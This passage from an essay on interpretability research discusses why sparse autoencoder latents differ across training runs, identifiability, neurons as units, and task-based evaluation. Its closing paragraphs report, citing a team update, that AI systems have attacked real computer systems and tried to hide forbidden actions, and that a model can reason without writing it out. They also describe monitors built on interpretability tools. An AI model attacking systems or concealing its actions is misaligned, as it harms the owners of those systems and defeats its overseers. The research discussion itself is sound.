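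Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima (settings that no small change improves). Training ends near whichever minimum it reaches from its random start. If this is the whole explanation, the result shows that training is an unreliable way to find the network's units, but not that the network has none. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with known units, and most of the SAE designs they tested still missed most of them.

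### Similar scores from different latents

Dictionaries can also have similar task scores without having the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the random start. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents trained on 5 million tokens matched those of the 500-million-token SAE by Paulo and Belrose's standard. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. For the basic ReLU design, the figures were 28% and 47%.

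Many SAEBench scores were already close to their full-data values by then. In one comparison of ReLU SAEs, the one trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on RAVEL, and the one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. Their automated interpretability scores were 0.703 and 0.712. When probed with one latent, they scored 0.756 and 0.805, a gap larger than the 0.035 that Chanin considers meaningful. The tests are therefore somewhat sensitive to the extra data, but someone who saw only the RAVEL scores would have no reason to suspect that most of the latents were different.

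The true overlap between independent runs may be even lower. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely among more than 16,000 latents unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights.

They also prove when two such SAEs should end up with the same latents. As the amount of data grows, the two dictionaries become the same apart from the order of their latents if four conditions hold:

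- both SAEs have the same design and training objective;
- both samples of data give an increasingly accurate estimate of the same underlying loss;
- training comes close to the lowest possible loss;
- every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same latents.

The last condition is called identifiability, and more data or better training cannot make up for its absence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that a lack of identifiability is a general problem for the field. They propose treating explanations of networks as statistical estimates, and think identifiability is critical to understanding why interpretability methods produce false discoveries and unstable results.

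If only the third condition fails, a better training method could recover a unique dictionary, but if the fourth fails, the objective has to change. Even a unique solution might be wrong. For example, an objective that rewards sparsity could select the dictionary with one latent per coloured shape every time.

### Instability caused by one direction

In one case, researchers have found where identifiability fails and largely repaired it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked each SAE's latents by how much zeroing each one raised the language model's loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. They had expected the most important latents to be the most reproducible, because the network should determine their directions most strongly.

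The cause was a few extremely large values that many language models produce on certain tokens. Because of these values, up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so it can rebuild that component in many ways.

Suppose the large component is (12, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) can produce it at strength 12. Two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also produce it if each has strength 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Many other pairs would also work. If a TopK SAE can have 64 active latents, both solutions fit within the limit and have zero error, so which one it learns depends on its random initialization.

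The cancellation also mostly explains why such latents look important. If an experimenter sets one of the pair to zero, the other leaves (6, −8), which adds a large error in a direction where there was nothing before. In the four models where Delisle and Tan checked this, removing only the part outside the main direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

A penalty on total strength breaks the tie, since the single latent needs 12 and the pair needs 20. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The basic ReLU design has this penalty already. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 latents that recurred:

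| Model | Variance along the main direction | TopK | ReLU with strength penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0 | 95.0 |

Their main repair subtracts the component along the main direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards, without changing the SAE's objective. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction of everything outside that direction also improved. Part of the instability therefore came from how the SAEs handled one unusual direction, and is not evidence about whether the network has units of its own.

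The repair was only partial, because sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. The latents responsible for the problem made up about 1% of each dictionary, so removing them could hardly change the overall figure. The repair also changed which latents counted as important. When Delisle and Tan kept the original GPT-2 dictionary but excluded latents aligned with the main direction, the new top 50 had an average effect on the loss of 0.013, compared with 0.097 for the old top 50.

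Someone who judged these dictionaries by probing alone would have missed the problem. Probing results with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average after the repair. But the repair raised the success rate of an editing task in Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 37.5%. In that task, the researchers used the top-ranked latents to change a sentence's subject from singular to plural or the reverse, so that the model would switch between "is" and "are".

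### Whether the unstable latents matter

The latents that still differ between runs may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar one in another run. The average probability was about 75%, but most latents had a match either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

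Delisle and Tan, studying the same language model, also found that more important latents were slightly more reproducible over whole dictionaries. The reversal they describe seems to contradict the result from Gerasimov and colleagues, but it affects only the top of the ranking, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of the activation space. For example, every point in a plane is a weighted sum of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Two SAEs could learn different pairs that span the same plane. The network's unit might then be the plane itself, with no correct way to divide it into latents. A correct decomposition could still exist, but it couldn't be written as a list of single directions.

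Their evidence for this is suggestive. The unstable latents concentrated in a region of the space that was similar across runs, but the region's effective dimension was roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%). Agreement on a region that large is weak evidence about any particular concept. The researchers also built artificial data in which SAEs recovered the right region without recovering the individual features. This shows that such an outcome is possible, but not that it explains most of the instability in GPT-2.

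Some researchers now treat consistency as a goal in itself. Gerasimov and colleagues describe attempts to improve it by tying latents to typical data points, giving them a fixed order, or training SAEs on text that the language model generated. They also built a new SAE from the most stable latents across many runs. The new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and remained competitive on SAEBench.

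Consistency lets others check a finding about an individual latent. But it doesn't show that the latent is correct, since a flaw in the training objective could produce the same mistake in every run. ReLU SAEs have the most reproducible top latents in Delisle and Tan's comparison, yet they did worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP in SAEBench.

### Neurons as the network's own units

The clearest recent defence of real units is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that the units are the network's own neurons, with no dictionary needed, and that researchers were wrong to give up on them. Cammarata helped find a well-known early example of superposition, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature in several unrelated dog neurons. In the essay, Cammarata retracts that reading because no later part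 of the network uses that combination of neurons.

Cammarata retrained versions of the same image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture. The last layer of the original had almost no interpretable neurons, whereas 99% to 100% of those in the improved version are easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% more have two related jobs.

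On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then extended to others connected to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The essay also offers an answer to the problem of choosing a dictionary size. In smaller image networks, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in larger ones, different neurons covered specific kinds. The network's size, rather than a researcher's preference, would then determine how specific its units are.

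A trained network has only one set of neurons, so this decomposition can't vary with an SAE's random start. But being unique doesn't make it correct. Being easy to describe doesn't either, since Heap and colleagues found good descriptions even for latents in random networks. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished architectures. Some evidence goes beyond descriptions. According to the reply, a second Goodfire post reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%.

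If Cammarata is right, SAEs' low scores are no evidence against the existence of a correct decomposition, because researchers using SAEs were looking for it in the wrong form. The task tests would still be useful, since researchers could run them on neurons too.

### When purposes would point to one dictionary

Judging by use and looking for one correct decomposition could also lead to the same place. Suppose one dictionary, D*, were at least as good as any other dictionary D on every task t:

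$$S_t(D^*) \ge S_t(D) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all } D$$

People with different purposes would then all choose D*. A natural explanation for its success would be that D* divides activations the same way the network does.

The network that represents colours and shapes separately shows how this might work, with its dictionaries of six latents (one per colour or shape) and nine (one per combination):

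| Task | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Detect blue things with one latent | Yes | No |
| Detect blue squares with one latent | No | Yes |
| Detect either with up to three latents | Yes | Yes |
| Give a blue square the colour of a red circle | Yes | No |

The last row is an interchange intervention of the kind RAVEL uses. With the six-latent dictionary, the experimenter copies the colour latents from the red circle into the blue square and leaves the shape latents alone, which gives a red square. With the nine-latent dictionary, the only active latents are "blue square" and "red circle", and no way of copying them produces a red square. If users may choose up to three latents, the six-latent dictionary is at least as good on every task and better on one. So performance on the tasks identifies the dictionary that matches the network, even though both dictionaries reconstruct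 every activation perfectly.

If users may choose only one latent for detection, neither dictionary is best at everything. The argument therefore works only if everyone uses the dictionaries under similar rules, or if D* is best under all reasonable rules. It also requires a best dictionary to exist, which is not guaranteed. Deshpande's result shows that, among codes with the same limited accuracy, each can be better than another for some target.

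Another difficulty is that if two different dictionaries were equally good at everything, we couldn't use their success to tell which was correct. The tasks must therefore be varied enough to separate any two dictionaries that differ in more than the order of their latents. Probing alone can't do this, because shuffling the directions doesn't change the score. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that dictionaries with different latents often score nearly the same even on SAEBench's wider set of tests.

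Even a dictionary that clearly wins might match human categories better than the network's own, since most of the tasks start from concepts that people have named. Tasks that depend on how the network uses its activations, such as the editing test in the last row, give better evidence, as do tasks that nobody used while developing the dictionary. If D* kept winning on new tasks of many kinds, that would be increasingly strong evidence, though not proof, that it matches the network.

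No current SAE comes close to being D*, since none of SAEBench's designs scored best on every test. Such a dictionary could still exist, because researchers tried only a few designs and trained them to reconstruct activations sparsely, not to serve every task. Training also may not reach the best solution, and Delisle and Tan showed that some of the failures can be fixed. Repeated failure is some evidence against D*, but only to the extent that the methods would have found it if it existed.

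A stronger reason to doubt D* would be an argument that nothing in the network determines which decomposition is correct. If a concept occupies a plane and later layers use all directions in it equally, better training could not reveal which two directions are correct. But researchers might still agree on the plane. Such an argument would show that the correct decomposition does not consist of single directions, and researchers could keep looking for one made of larger units.

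### Working without an answer

The DeepMind team's history shows that judging by use can inform the search for real units. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team worked on SAEs for much of 2024 because they might provide an interpretable representation of any activation. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether SAEs did this. New designs had lower error at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what lower error would let people do. The team says it learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks, such as testing its prediction that probes on a few latents would generalise better to unfamiliar data.

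The prediction followed from the idea that latents match real concepts, so its failure was evidence against that idea as well as against a tool. The post says that success on a good proxy task should make researchers believe they are closer to their real goal. Someone whose goal is the correct decomposition can apply the same rule by choosing tasks on which a dictionary with the wrong units would probably fail.

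However, people who choose tasks for their practical value may not choose the ones that would show whether networks have units of their own. Detecting harmful requests is useful, but a dense probe's success at it provides little evidence about units. The reader who cited Newton and Darwin also worries that the field is giving up on deep understanding, and that newcomers may do so before they know what they have given up. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. They disagree about how to make progress, and neither offers evidence about whether such units exist.

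Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research, studying how models think at several levels of abstraction.

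Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These would be good reasons to change priorities whether or not a correct decomposition exists.

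Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas researchers are making progress on tools that translate internal activity into text. This is evidence about what researchers can achieve soon, and a correct decomposition might still exist but take many years to find. A useful monitor can work without one, because it only has to catch enough of the worrying behaviour. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Establishing that a model will never lie still requires something close to the complete list that researchers in the earlier programme were looking for.
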